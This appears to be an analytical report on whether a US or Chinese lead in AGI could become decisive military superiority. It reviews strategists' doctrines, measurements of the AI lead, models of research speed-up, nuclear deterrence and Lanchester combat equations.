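# Whether an AGI lead would convert into decisive military superiority

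## The claim, its terms and where the AI race stands

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work. The United States and China lead in trying to build it. Some strategists and AI company leaders expect that whichever state gets well ahead could overpower every rival, including nuclear powers. Others expect AI to change war a good deal without giving any one state that kind of superiority. A government that believes a large lead would be decisive has a reason to race, and also a reason to attack a rival that seems about to win.

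### What the proponents hold

The boldest statement of the claim comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) found many readers in government and the technology industry. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) groups such statements under the name "dominance doctrine". It quotes Aschenbrenner as writing that the military advantage from superhuman AI "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents", and that a lead of "mere months" might be enough. The reasoning is that AI good enough to do AI research would turn a small lead in AI into a very large one, and would then do the same for a lead in weapons.

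Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a weaker claim. Amadori and colleagues quote him as writing that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", which does not require disarming anybody. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, are closer to Aschenbrenner on what is possible. They suggest that a nation with sole possession of superhuman AI might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. But they also expect rivals to foresee this and sabotage the leader's data centres first, and much of their paper is about keeping that threat credible so that no nation tries to gain such dominance.

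Amadori and colleagues describe an opposing "replacement doctrine", whose holders think AI will take over much or most human work but won't produce any military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the others. The premise is also in doubt. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that many leaders of the top AI companies think superintelligence could arrive in three to five years. But it "is not a given", he writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, and other researchers are more sceptical.

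Most of these statements concern superintelligence, which is well beyond AGI. In this report, it means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field that matters for power, though some writers reserve the word for a system that outdoes all of humanity combined. AGI is the earlier stage, and a state that reaches it first might use it to reach superintelligence first. An "AI lead" is the number of calendar months by which one state's best AI is ahead of a rival's.

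### What "decisive" can mean

People use "decisive military superiority" to describe very different outcomes. At the modest end, better AI improves a state's odds in a regional war, such as one over Taiwan. The loser may lose an island or a fleet but remain a great power.

Hendrycks and colleagues name two larger outcomes. "Subnuclear dominance" is the ability to beat a rival in any war that stays below the nuclear level. Their candidate weapons include a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. The rival can still retaliate with nuclear missiles, which limits what the dominant state can safely demand. A "strategic monopoly" removes that limit by taking away the rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The proposed means are sensors that reveal submarines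 (a "transparent ocean"), AI that pinpoints mobile missile launchers, and a missile defence that stops any missiles the rival still launches.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set an even more demanding standard. It introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The end state Bostrom had in mind was a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. To reach it, the United States would need more than a strategic monopoly over China, because Russia and several smaller states also have nuclear weapons.

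Bostrom distinguished having such an advantage from being willing to use it. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale disagrees, arguing that a weapon its owner would never use hardly counts. A plague that killed 99 per cent of humanity might suit a terrorist group but would be useless to a democracy. The post proposes a test that is easier to apply, under which a state has a decisive strategic advantage if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own, while it continues to develop. This definition does not require open war, because a state may be able to stop others just by threatening to use a weapon that it can safely reveal.

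### From a better model to a political result

Between a better AI model and any of these outcomes there are several steps, and different kinds of evidence bear on different ones.

| Link | What has to happen | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI | One state's best systems get ahead and stay ahead | Measurements of AI systems |
| Faster research | The AI speeds up weapons research as well as software work | Argument, formal models, measurements |
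| A working design | Something passes physical tests | Engineering studies |
| Production | Factories turn out enough of it at a bearable cost | Formal models, engineering studies |
| Fielding | Units receive it, train with it and change how they fight | History, the record of armed forces using AI |
| Success against an enemy who reacts | The weapon still works after the other side has adapted | History, current wars, cyber tests, exercises |
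| A political result | The rival gives in, or the leader is willing to strike | History, exercises, expert judgement |

A transparent ocean, in which submarines could no longer hide, would first require a model good enough to find a new way of detecting them. Engineers would have to test the method at sea, in bad weather and over large areas, and then someone would have to build and deploy the sensors in quantity. Crews would have to learn to track many submarines at once and sink them on order. The other navy might notice, and could use decoys, keep its submarines in defended waters or cut the sensors' cables. Even then, a government would have to decide what to demand and whether to risk an attack.

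The usual objections to the strong claim apply to particular links. pimpale lists several. A "wonder weapon" (a single new capability expected to decide a war by itself) may need energy, physical experiments and other slow and costly things besides intelligence. It may be hard to fit into an existing military, or it may fail in the field after working in tests. Its secrets may also leak to the rival.

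A break at any one link stops the conversion for that weapon, so a solid negative finding about production, for example, is enough to defeat the case for it, while a solid positive one leaves six other links open. This makes the strong claim look fragile, perhaps more than it should, because the links are not independent. An AI that far outdid human engineers at design would probably also help with factories, training and tactics. It could also choose weapons that depend on fewer links, most obviously cyberweapons, which need computers but no new factory.

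### Why nuclear retaliation sets the bar

Nuclear deterrence rests on the expectation that whoever strikes first will suffer a nuclear strike in return. To make this believable, a nuclear state keeps some of its weapons where an attacker will have trouble finding them or destroying them all at once, such as on submarines at sea, on mobile launchers or in hardened silos. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack is called "second-strike capability". When two states both have it, neither gains by striking first, a situation strategists call mutual assured destruction. To escape that situation, a state would need a "disarming first strike", an attack meant to destroy or disable all of an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used.

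"All" is a severe requirement. A strike that destroyed 99% of a 500-warhead arsenal would leave five warheads, which can destroy five cities. Even a huge ordinary military advantage does not change this. A state could win every air and sea battle against a nuclear power and still have to stop short of threatening that power's survival.

pimpale breaks deterrence down into three conditions, each of which an attacker might try to remove:

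- The victim's leaders must be alive, in contact with their forces and willing to order retaliation. A "decapitation" strike on the leadership and its communications aims at this condition.
- Enough weapons must survive to carry out the order. A "counterforce" strike goes after the missiles, bombers and submarines themselves.
- The retaliation must hurt the attacker in a way the attacker cares about. Missile defences or a national system of shelters could blunt it, and a ruler indifferent to the loss of cities might not mind it.

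To gain a strategic monopoly, the leader has to defeat at least one of these conditions and be confident beforehand that it will. The strongest version of the claim therefore needs a kind of evidence that the weaker versions don't. Proof that AI-guided drones win land battles would support claims of better odds in a regional war, and maybe even of subnuclear dominance, but it would be almost no help in judging whether anyone can find every submarine.

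The political link also remains unsettled, because leaders who are able to strike may choose not to. From the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, while the Soviet Union had no comparable force yet. Some senior American officers argued for a preventive war. As pimpale recounts, President Eisenhower recoiled from the expected deaths, saying there "aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

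### How large the US lead is

The latest published estimate is that the leading American laboratories are six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts. Dan Wang gives this range in *America and China*, published on 12 November 2026 in Freedom Frequency, the Hoover Institution's online magazine. It agrees fairly well with the measurements from earlier in the year.

The best documented of those comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). The method is borrowed from the scoring of school exams, with models as the students and test tasks as the questions. Each model has an unknown capability θ and each task an unknown difficulty δ. The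 chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when capability and difficulty are equal and approaches one as capability increasingly exceeds difficulty. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks, covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and weighted each field equally. The lag is roughly the time since the American frontier was at the Chinese model's current level. DeepSeek V4 came out level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

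Eight months amounted to a large gap in capability. On CAISI's scale, every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that the Chinese model solves half the time, the American one should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

How far behind V4 appears depends heavily on the choice of tests. On DeepSeek's own published results, it looked only two months behind. CAISI included some private tests, which developers cannot train on, and the gap on those was wider. On one, which involved moving software between programming languages, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. Both models scored above 95 per cent on the mathematics competitions, so those tests are no longer useful for comparing them.

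Two Chinese models released over the summer changed estimates of the American lead. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model, released in June, about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of six months. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the top American models in a public ranking for one kind of web programming. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the lead was gone. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, more cautiously suggested that it had shrunk to perhaps three to five months.

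Government test results were less favorable to K3, at least on hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 reached, on average, step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire took that assessment to show a lag of about six months in cyber capability, and put China six to eight months behind overall. McGuire also cited a White House statement that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips and on data taken from American models by "distillation", which means training on a rival model's answers to a huge number of questions. If that is right, part of China's position depends on access that Washington could try to cut off, and a leader's own products can help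 the follower keep up.

The gap has been fairly steady so far. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress with its own index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Wang's range for November 2026 is around that average. If AI is already speeding up AI research, the effect has not visibly produced a runaway American lead, though the proponents expect one only at a later stage.

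All the measured figures compare publicly available models, but the leading laboratories have stronger ones that they have not released. A commenter in the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* argues that internal models are the ones that count in a race to automate AI research, and notes that Anthropic already had its Mythos model in February 2026, before outsiders could use it. The commenter guesses that Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an earlier model, within a couple of weeks of finishing it. If other Chinese models come out as quickly, the true American lead is longer than the published one, though tests of public models cannot show by how much.

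Measuring a lead in months also leaves out how many AI systems each country can run. Dan Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a nation's power will depend on how many AI chips it has to run its systems as well as on how capable those systems are. Two states with equally capable models could therefore have very different numbers of AI systems doing weapons research.

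## The argument that a short AI lead becomes a long weapons lead

People who think a seven-month AI lead could be decisive expect AI to speed up weapons development. At the current pace, a country seven months behind its rival would hardly be behind at all. Work on the first of the US Navy's Columbia-class missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even a modest change to a nuclear warhead usually takes about ten years, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

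### From AI research to weapons research

Aschenbrenner sets out much of this case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* about competition with China. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems become good enough to do the work of AI researchers. Their developer can run many copies day and night, so AI improves faster, and the improved AI is better still at AI research. The usual name for this loop is an "intelligence explosion".
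2. During the loop, a few months make an enormous difference. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Aschenbrenner explains that the country in front could have far superhuman systems while its rival's are still at about human level.
3. The leader turns its AI to the rest of science and engineering. Aschenbrenner expects a hundred years of discoveries to fit into a decade, according to a summary of the essays, AI Law Wiki's *Situational Awareness*.
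4. Robots build the resulting weapons in huge numbers. One of Aschenbrenner's examples is robot factories that turn out thousands of interceptors for every missile the enemy has.

Hendrycks and colleagues take the same sequence seriously. Amodei's hopes are more modest. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote him as wanting a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991". In 1991 the Soviet Union collapsed and an American-led coalition routed Iraq in the Gulf War, but the Soviet nuclear arsenal survived intact.

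Katzke and Futerman, who oppose a race to superintelligence, explain what the case for one has to assume. One assumption is that military capability will jump very quickly, because a gradual improvement would give other states time to build their own systems and keep up. Another is that the new weapons will defeat nuclear deterrence.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that research would speed up because AI would add so much research effort. The world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total amount of mental work that AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. If the human total grows by 4 per cent a year, AI's grows by at least 2,000 per cent, a 21-fold increase. At that rate, AI labour equal to 1 per cent of all human research would equal about four times all human research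 two years later. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that this could bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

The growth in AI labour seems to me less doubtful than the step from labour to progress.

A hundred times as much thinking will not produce a hundred times as much technology if the thinkers spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

### What seven months would buy

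A short AI lead could become a long weapons lead if AI greatly speeds up weapons research. Suppose, for illustration, that two countries start with equally good weapons. The leader gets an AI that makes its weapons research run ten times faster, and the rival gets an equal AI seven months later. By then the leader has done research that would have taken 70 months at the old pace, while the rival has done seven months' worth. The leader is 63 months ahead, or more than five years.

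*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years after AI began to outperform people at most tasks.

But in the example the rival now works ten times faster too, and it gets through those 63 months of research in 6.3 months. From then on, it finishes each design a little over six months after the leader does. (If it had done no research at all while it waited for its AI, the delay would be the full seven months.)

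A lot depends on how long it takes to get from a finished design to a weapon in the field. If that takes three years and the rival is six months behind, the rival will have the same design about two and a half years before the leader's first units are ready. It can spend that time on countermeasures, meaning devices, tactics or changes of posture that make the weapon less effective, and it will field its own version six months after the leader does. A weapon that the leader can field in a few weeks is much more dangerous. New software for existing drones might be ready that quickly, and the leader could use it before the rival understood how it worked.

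The lead could also become decisive if research kept accelerating. If the leader's research eventually ran at 100 times the old pace, seven months of work would equal about 58 years at that old pace. The rival would still be only seven months behind, but during those months it would face designs decades ahead of its own.

### A lead without a sudden takeoff

Many people who doubt that one project will suddenly leave everyone behind expect AI progress to be fast but widely shared. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project might gain such an advantage even then. He started from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

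Kokotajlo's first claim was that, on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by about 1860, and Germany in 1939 would have been a heavy favourite against the entire world of 1910. (The German example is weaker than it looks, because the oil industry of 1910 would have struggled to fuel Germany's tanks and aircraft.) If a 30-year lead was enough then, and everything now happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to three years should be enough.

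Kokotajlo thought a leading project could keep such a lead because it would benefit from everyone's public research while hoarding its own. He did not expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. He put the chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more. But he overstates the size of a six-month lead when he equates it with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months is equivalent to five to 50 years.

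Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake and withdrew the key argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, as public research would, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks a great deal.

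A little algebra makes the point exact. Let technology grow at a rate g, so that its level after time t is e^(gt). A leader that is ahead by a time τ then has technology e^(gτ) times as good as its rival's. There are two ways for growth to become ten times faster:

- **Both sides speed up on the same date**, because they share the AI that causes the speed-up. The leader's technology is still e^(gτ) times as good, but the rival now closes that gap in τ/10. A seven-month lead shrinks to three weeks.
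- **Each side speeds up only when its own AI is good enough.** The rival follows the leader's path τ later, so the lead stays at seven months. The leader's technology becomes e^(10gτ) times as good, a gap that would have taken 70 months to open at the old pace.

American companies do some of both, selling access to their best public models and keeping stronger ones to themselves. Kokotajlo still thought that a company with 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead. He also quoted Christiano as agreeing that a major power, unlike a company, might pull ahead and "eventually be able to win a war handily".

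One commenter asked whether the ability to win might depend on the lead in ideas after all. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe", and the question is still open. A lead in ideas matters most if the leader can turn ideas into weapons almost at once. The slower that conversion is, the more the lead in calendar time matters.

### The work that AI does not speed up

Suppose that AI accelerates a share p of the work in a weapons programme by a factor s, and leaves the rest alone. The accelerated part now takes p/s of the original time and the rest still takes 1 − p, so

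speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes half of the work ten times faster, a ten-year programme still takes 5.5 years. A better AI could save at most another six months, because the other half would still take five years.

| Share of the work that AI accelerates | Ten-year programme, that share 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
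| 50% | 5.5 years | 5.05 years | 5 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1.1 years | 1 year |
| 99% | 1.1 years | 0.2 years | 0.1 years |

This greatly weakens the example of the seven-month lead. If half the work is accelerated tenfold, the whole programme runs only 1.8 times faster. In seven months the leader would do just under 13 months of work at the old pace, putting it less than six months ahead of the rival instead of more than five years.

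A defender of the strong claim can answer that p is not fixed. AI could pick designs that need less testing, or replace some tests with simulations. American laboratories have maintained nuclear warheads without explosive tests since 1992, partly by simulation, though they could check their models against many earlier test results. AI could also run several stages of a programme at once. The formula assumes that each stage waits for the one before, which makes it too pessimistic for a government willing to build factories before it has finished testing.

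No source here has a measured value of p for a weapons programme.

Generous and colleagues give examples of how uneven the effect of AI has been. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy on the hardest problems in a protein-structure competition rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that rate, researchers would have matched the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold in the 2070s. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than conventional simulations, a gain that faster computers alone would not have achieved until about 2045. AI also identified nearly 400,000 new stable materials, when the usual rate was about 2,500 a year.

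All three are computational results, and someone still has to make a new material and test whether it is useful in a missile or a submarine. Generous and colleagues worry that science may soon move much faster than the programmes that are supposed to keep American forces ahead. As of November 2025 they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority, though they added that other countries would keep such a breakthrough secret.

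### How much AI speeds up research in 2026

The evidence is strongest for software. METR, which tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. This horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. If that trend continued, the horizon would reach a working month in nine or ten months.

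Forecasters also take a large speed-up more seriously once AI can handle month-long projects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study about whether AI might soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. Forecasters put the chance at 18 per cent in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects. Even then, they thought a threefold speed-up was unlikely, let alone a tenfold one. The report also warns that tests leave out much of what makes real research slow, such as ambiguous goals and the long time it can take to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model.

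AI companies already use AI for much of their own work. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90 per cent of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its AI. Programming is only one part of research, so this doesn't mean research was going ten times faster. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into an organisation among the things that could dampen the acceleration.

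Mathematics has neither problem to the same degree, and AI has made major progress there. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and it solved or made progress on 372 of them. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that in November, a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, on the third day of a run.

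A success rate of about 9 per cent is very good when attempts are cheap and a computer can check many of the answers. Generous and colleagues had made the same point about military research a year earlier. They estimated that a team of six experts might need a year and perhaps a million dollars to produce one promising idea for breaking a code. AI could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars, so it would be worth using even if each attempt had only a tiny chance of success. They put shaped charges (explosives that focus their blast) and new ways of identifying submarines in the same class. The submarine example fits less well, because somebody has to test a new sensor at sea.

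A much bolder projection about submarines comes from Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper whose first author also co-wrote the Los Alamos one. They ask the reader to "consider a world" in which AI has raised the rate of progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. The next ten years would then bring a century of progress. By 2040, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment, sensing would be about fifty years ahead of the level planners would have expected by the end of that submarine's life.

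This is a thought experiment, and Pruet and colleagues say they avoid predicting timelines. They offer some reasons to take it seriously. Researchers are using AI to pick out the faint magnetic signals of submarines, and AI shows promise in the search for better superconductors, which could make detectors more sensitive. But Pruet and colleagues report no confirmed superconductor breakthroughs and very few measurements of AI's effect on science in general. The bottleneck formula implies that a tenfold speed-up would require AI to accelerate more than 90 per cent of the work, including sea trials. In *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, Sanchez examines the detection technologies themselves and expects only evolutionary gains from AI.

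### Whether better and faster decisions win wars

A country with AGI might not easily defeat a rival without it. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) argues that AGI's two obvious advantages, better and faster decisions, are worth less in war than they seem.

Better decisions have limits against a sensible enemy, which makes itself hard to predict. If an attacker can use either of two roads and the defender chooses which one to guard by tossing a coin, no amount of intelligence will let the attacker guess right more than half the time. Game theorists call this kind of random choice a mixed strategy. Weisiger's historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940, which succeeded through deception but was also a huge gamble. If the French and British had moved forces to the Ardennes sooner, they might have cut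 off the German army. An AGI might have found the best plan available, but that plan would still have been risky.

Weisiger adds that breaking through a well-prepared defence means heavy losses, even by the best route. Today's AI has impressive successes but also makes strange, basic mistakes, and an enemy would look hard for similar weaknesses in a military AGI. He thinks AGI could most plausibly outdo people by a wide margin in cyberattack, but he sees no reliable way for it to reach systems that are physically disconnected from outside networks.

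Choosing which road to guard by coin toss protects a defender against an attacker who guesses well, but not against one with better weapons. If the attacker wins nine times out of ten even on the guarded road, the defender's choice hardly matters. Weisiger's point about unpredictability is therefore a good answer to the idea of AGI as a brilliant general, but a much weaker answer to Aschenbrenner, who is mostly thinking of AGI as a way to develop weapons.

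Pruet and colleagues also offer a reply on generalship, based on how many decisions ahead each side can plan. Some moves look attractive at first and turn out badly only much later, and their classic example is a change in supply routes. If one side can see twelve decisions ahead and the other only eight, the first can set traps that the second cannot recognise. Choosing at random does little to help a commander who has mistaken a trap for a good option. But nobody has shown how far ahead even a very capable AI could plan in a real war, where information is poor and accidents are common.

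Weisiger accepts that AGI might direct drone swarms fast enough to overwhelm local defences, or reveal almost everything on a battlefield, but he doubts that the effect would last. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple nets, and any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target. Heavy firepower destroys equipment quickly, so the leading country would have to keep replacing it, and its factories would limit what its AGI could achieve. A rival with good AI short of AGI would already have many of the benefits of speed. Advanced AI might also make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to attack, which would help the side that wants to keep what it has.

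If the leader's research runs ten times faster, the leader can also respond to countermeasures ten times faster, at least until the rival catches up. That helps a lot in a contest over jamming and software, but less against nets, which are cheap and need almost no research.

Weisiger's last objections are political. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to impose the governments it wanted. He thinks that even with a reliable nuclear monopoly, a country would struggle to win many everyday disputes. These objections matter most for a leader that wants to rule its rival, because one that only wanted to stop the rival's AI and weapons programmes would need much less cooperation from the population.

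Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike while nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies in effect that a large AI lead could change those conditions. The answer depends on what sensors and interceptors can physically do, so general argument cannot settle it.

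### How large a lead is large enough

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether any level of AI capability would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage over every rival below it, including one just a level behind. Advocates of a race often seem to assume that such a level exists. But AI at level 30 might give a decisive advantage over a rival at level 15 and not over one at level 29. Reaching AGI first would then decide very little, and the outcome would depend on how far ahead the leader could get.

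Nobody has a scale for converting the measured American lead in AI into military levels. A model with 14 times the odds of solving a test problem may be one level ahead or ten.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why a very large lead would be hard to build:

- Following is easier than leading. They cite work by Brundage and Werner which argues that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so each advance at the frontier costs more. A follower can catch up more cheaply, partly by training on the leader's answers.
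- The rival can steal the model. On a five-level scale of security, AI companies are generally at level two or three, and only the top level would keep out a determined effort by a well-resourced state. They do not expect a quick fix of a few months to get companies even to level four.
- The rival can sabotage the leader's data centres, as Hendrycks and colleagues also expect, or fire missiles at them.

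Rendall and colleagues, who include both of these authors, note that other writers also expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of this is conclusive. Better AI might find more efficient ways of training its successor, which would let the leader pull away even if extra chips and data brought diminishing returns. It might also help companies protect their models from theft. A country that stole a model would still need chips to run it, and on Wang's estimate of computing capacity, China could run only about a seventh as many copies as the United States. Pruet and colleagues treat it as unknown whether a country with ten times its adversary's computing power would make discoveries decisively faster.

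The obvious objection to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum is that an intelligence explosion would carry the leader through many levels before anyone could steal or bomb anything. They reply that the faster and less carefully AI is developed, the more likely its developers are to lose control of it, in which case no state has the advantage. This counts against the claim that a government would end up holding the weapons, though it does not show that the technological gap would be small. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also the scenario in which the risk of losing control is highest.

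## Models of numbers, cost and growth

Simple models can show how much better a country's weapons would have to be to beat a rival that has more of them, makes them more cheaply or has a larger economy. They can do this even without a way to estimate how much military strength an AI lead would add.

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, published *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* in January 2026. Zachary Burdette and six colleagues split warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, they asked how each would change if AI removed human brainpower as a bottleneck.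 This assumption is useful because more intelligence alone would not remove any limits that remain under it.

Information is one such limit. Headquarters and forward units each know things the other doesn't, and Burdette and colleagues expect this to remain true however clever both become. They therefore expect armed forces to keep "mission command", in which senior officers set the goals and local units decide how to reach them, rather than put one AI general in charge of everything or let swarms of drones make their own decisions. They also see ways for AI to help forces hide and to make software harder to attack.

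### Three times the numbers against nine times the quality

The result comes from a pair of equations that Frederick Lanchester proposed in 1916, as *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) recounts. Suppose a blue air force with B aircraft fights a red one with R. Each blue aircraft destroys red ones at a rate b, and each red aircraft destroys blue ones at a rate r. Then

dB/dt = −rR

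dR/dt = −bB

Each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. Multiplying the first equation by bB and the second by rR makes their right-hand sides identical, so bB² − rR² stays constant throughout the battle. Blue wins if bB² is larger than rR² at the start. This is Lanchester's square law, under which a force's strength is proportional to the quality of its units and to the square of their number. The number is squared because an extra aircraft adds to its own side's fire and also gives the enemy one more target. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) gives the rule of thumb that an army facing twice its own numbers needs to be more than four times as effective.

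In RAND's example, 300 autonomous fighters with a 9-to-1 advantage in quality face 950 simpler drones. Strength is quality times the square of numbers, so the fighters' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500. The drones win with about 304 survivors, the square root of the difference, after losing about 646 to destroy all 300 fighters.

In this battle, each fighter kills at nine times the rate that a drone does, but the fighters destroy only about two drones for every fighter lost because so many more drones are shooting at them. ScienceBlog incorrectly describes the fighters as killing nine drones for every loss.

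The figure of nine comes from fighter aircraft in 1945. Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller aircraft. Three times as many Mustangs would have cancelled that advantage, since three squared is nine. Burdette and colleagues suggest that nine is about the largest advantage anyone can get over a sophisticated rival.

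The result depends heavily on that ceiling, because the drones' margin is thin. If the fighters were a little more than ten times as good as the drones, 300 of them would beat 950 drones. If they were 100 times as good, the other side would need 3,000 drones to draw. People who expect superintelligence to be decisive think it will break such historical records, so one record from 1945 won't persuade them. Under the square law, though, their claim requires the leader's quality advantage to exceed the square of the rival's advantage in numbers.

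Cost strengthens the case for drones. In the past, a side that chose quantity usually had to spend more in total to make up for its inferior machines. RAND estimates that a J-20, China's most advanced crewed fighter in service, costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly like the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At that price, the 950 drones would cost as much as 202 J-20s, about two-thirds of the price of 300. For the price of 300 J-20s, a side could buy 1,410 drones, and the J-20s would have to be more than 22 times as good (4.7 squared) to beat them. According to ScienceBlog, a robotic aircraft needs no ejection seat, life support or pilot training, and an air force can store it for years like a missile.

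It is less certain that such aircraft will stay cheap. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) reports a claim by the Valkyrie's maker, Kratos, that it could build several hundred a year at $2 million to $5 million each. An F-35, the main new American fighter, costs about $80 million. But in 1979 the Pentagon official Norman Augustine found that the cost of a fighter had risen about tenfold every 20 years since 1910, according to *Updating Augustine's Law* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Burdette and colleagues warn the Pentagon against loading every drone with the best of everything, which would be the usual way for a $5 million aircraft to end up costing $50 million.

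### When numbers count for less

*Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) explains that the square law suits battles in which both sides can aim or concentrate their fire. If combat is more like a series of one-on-one duels, a linear law applies, and strength is quality times number. The 300 fighters then have a strength of 2,700 against the drones' 950, and they win with a loss of about 106 aircraft.

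They would also beat the 1,410 drones that the same money could buy. The drones are therefore the better purchase under only one of the two laws. Real air combat probably lies somewhere between them. Fighters that can see farther and shoot from beyond the drones' range would fight a few drones at a time, and the rest of the swarm would contribute nothing until it got close.

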